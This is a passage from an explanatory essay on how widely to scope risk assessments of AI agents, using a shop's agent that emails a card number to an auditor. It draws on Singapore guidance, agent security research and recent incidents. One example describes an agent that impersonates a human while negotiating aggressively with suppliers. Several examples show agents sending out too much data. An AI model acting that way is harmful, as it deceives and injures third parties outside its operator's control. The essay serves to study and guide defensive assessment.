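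Government guidance covers outside suppliers more fully than outside recipients. IMDA's advice on vendor disclosures helps when the shop buys its agent, because the shop can ask for the disclosures before it signs the contract. The advice helps less with the auditor's agent, which the shop may not know about.

CSA's final addendum allows different scopes. Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* explains that owners should assess the system's autonomy and model the threats to it, and can also use taint tracing. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the addendum's measures are voluntary. An owner could therefore follow the general approach without tracing data into another organisation.

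IMDA may offer more specific advice. Computer Weekly reported that the authority was developing guidelines for testing agentic applications and regards its existing framework as a "living document".

Irreversible actions can justify closer examination even when the chain is short. Dayos considered reversibility when it chose its agent's tasks. The harm furthest from the agent is not necessarily the hardest to undo. In the shop's example, the email is the hardest step to reverse, because the shop cannot make the auditor forget the card number. The card issuer could unblock the card within minutes, although the customer might already have missed a train or a rent payment.

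Undoing an action can also cause new problems. One security risk that Ghosh and colleagues list for agents is a rollback procedure that is not idempotent, meaning that repeating it can change the result. If an agent reverses a payment, receives no confirmation and tries again, the procedure might return the money twice. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that without reliable logs it is hard to attribute harmful actions or recover safely. An assessor who marks an action as reversible should therefore find out who would reverse it and how they would know what to reverse.

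Limiting an agent's possible effects in advance, as the UK AI Security Institute advised after its July 2026 incident, can also make the scope easier to choose. If the shop's agent could read only the payment's date and amount, assessors would not need to work out where the card number might go after the email.

### The choice between a narrow and a wide scope

A practical advantage of a narrow scope is that assessors can finish the work. AgentRaft's stopping point, for example, let Lin and colleagues count how many of their tests sent too much data. If the shop changes a tool, it can rerun the same tests to see whether the result has improved. The shop controls everything up to step 2, so it can also fix most of what it finds.

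The main objection is that harm can extend beyond what the company controls. Ghosh and colleagues include damage to third parties in their definition of harm, and argue that assessors should consider the second-order effects a weakness in one component can have elsewhere. One of their examples is an agent that searches the web, starts contacting suppliers and negotiates aggressively while impersonating a human. An assessment that considered only the user's data might find nothing wrong, even though the suppliers have a legitimate complaint. The July 2026 incidents are real cases in which the people at risk were outside the organisation running the agents.

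But Ghosh and colleagues also explain that a wide assessment is difficult because failures often come from interactions between models, memory, outside services and users, which can hide their cause and make them hard to reproduce. Their tests of NVIDIA's research assistant ended at its final report and did not examine what a reader, or a reader's agent, might do with it. That limit was sensible for an experiment, but it shows how hard it is to measure all the harm their definition covers.

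Uncertainty grows quickly with each outside step. Suppose the shop's assessor is 80% confident about what happens at each of steps 3, 4 and 5. If those judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 51% (0.8³). The number of systems can grow too. If the agent's output goes to three outside systems, and each system passes something on to three more, there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 systems within three transfers. A diagram of all 39 might look thorough but be mostly guesses.

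Assessors have the most reason to follow the effects further when the recipient acts automatically. A human auditor who reads the shop's email might notice the wrong date, or at least call the shop before reporting the customer, but an agent may do neither. Assessors have less reason to look further when they cannot learn what the recipient does. A guess about the card issuer's response would then add little, whereas checking the date and removing the card number before step 2 would reduce the harm whatever happens afterwards.

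### What to disclose about paths not followed

There is little guidance on this. NVIDIA's article, for example, has no rules for reporting the paths an assessor did not examine. Lin and colleagues set a useful precedent by stating that AgentRaft does not cover data transfers within the user's trust domain. Readers then know that a clean result does not rule out an unnecessary copy of the card number in the agent's memory.

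An assessment should also state its thresholds, because a manager who does not know them can learn little from a list of the risks that passed. It should state any software limits too, such as SCAN-MCP's cap on the length of a chain.

Snyk recommends that people who approve agents' changes see a plain-language summary, the assumptions behind the change, how much of the system it affects, and how to recover if it turns out to be wrong. Managers who accept residual risk would need much the same information. An assessor could tell the shop's managers that the analysis ended when the email reached the auditor, that nobody established whether the auditor uses an agent, and that the shop cannot recall the message. Without those details, the managers might take the absence of findings after step 2 to mean that the later steps are safe, when nobody examined them.
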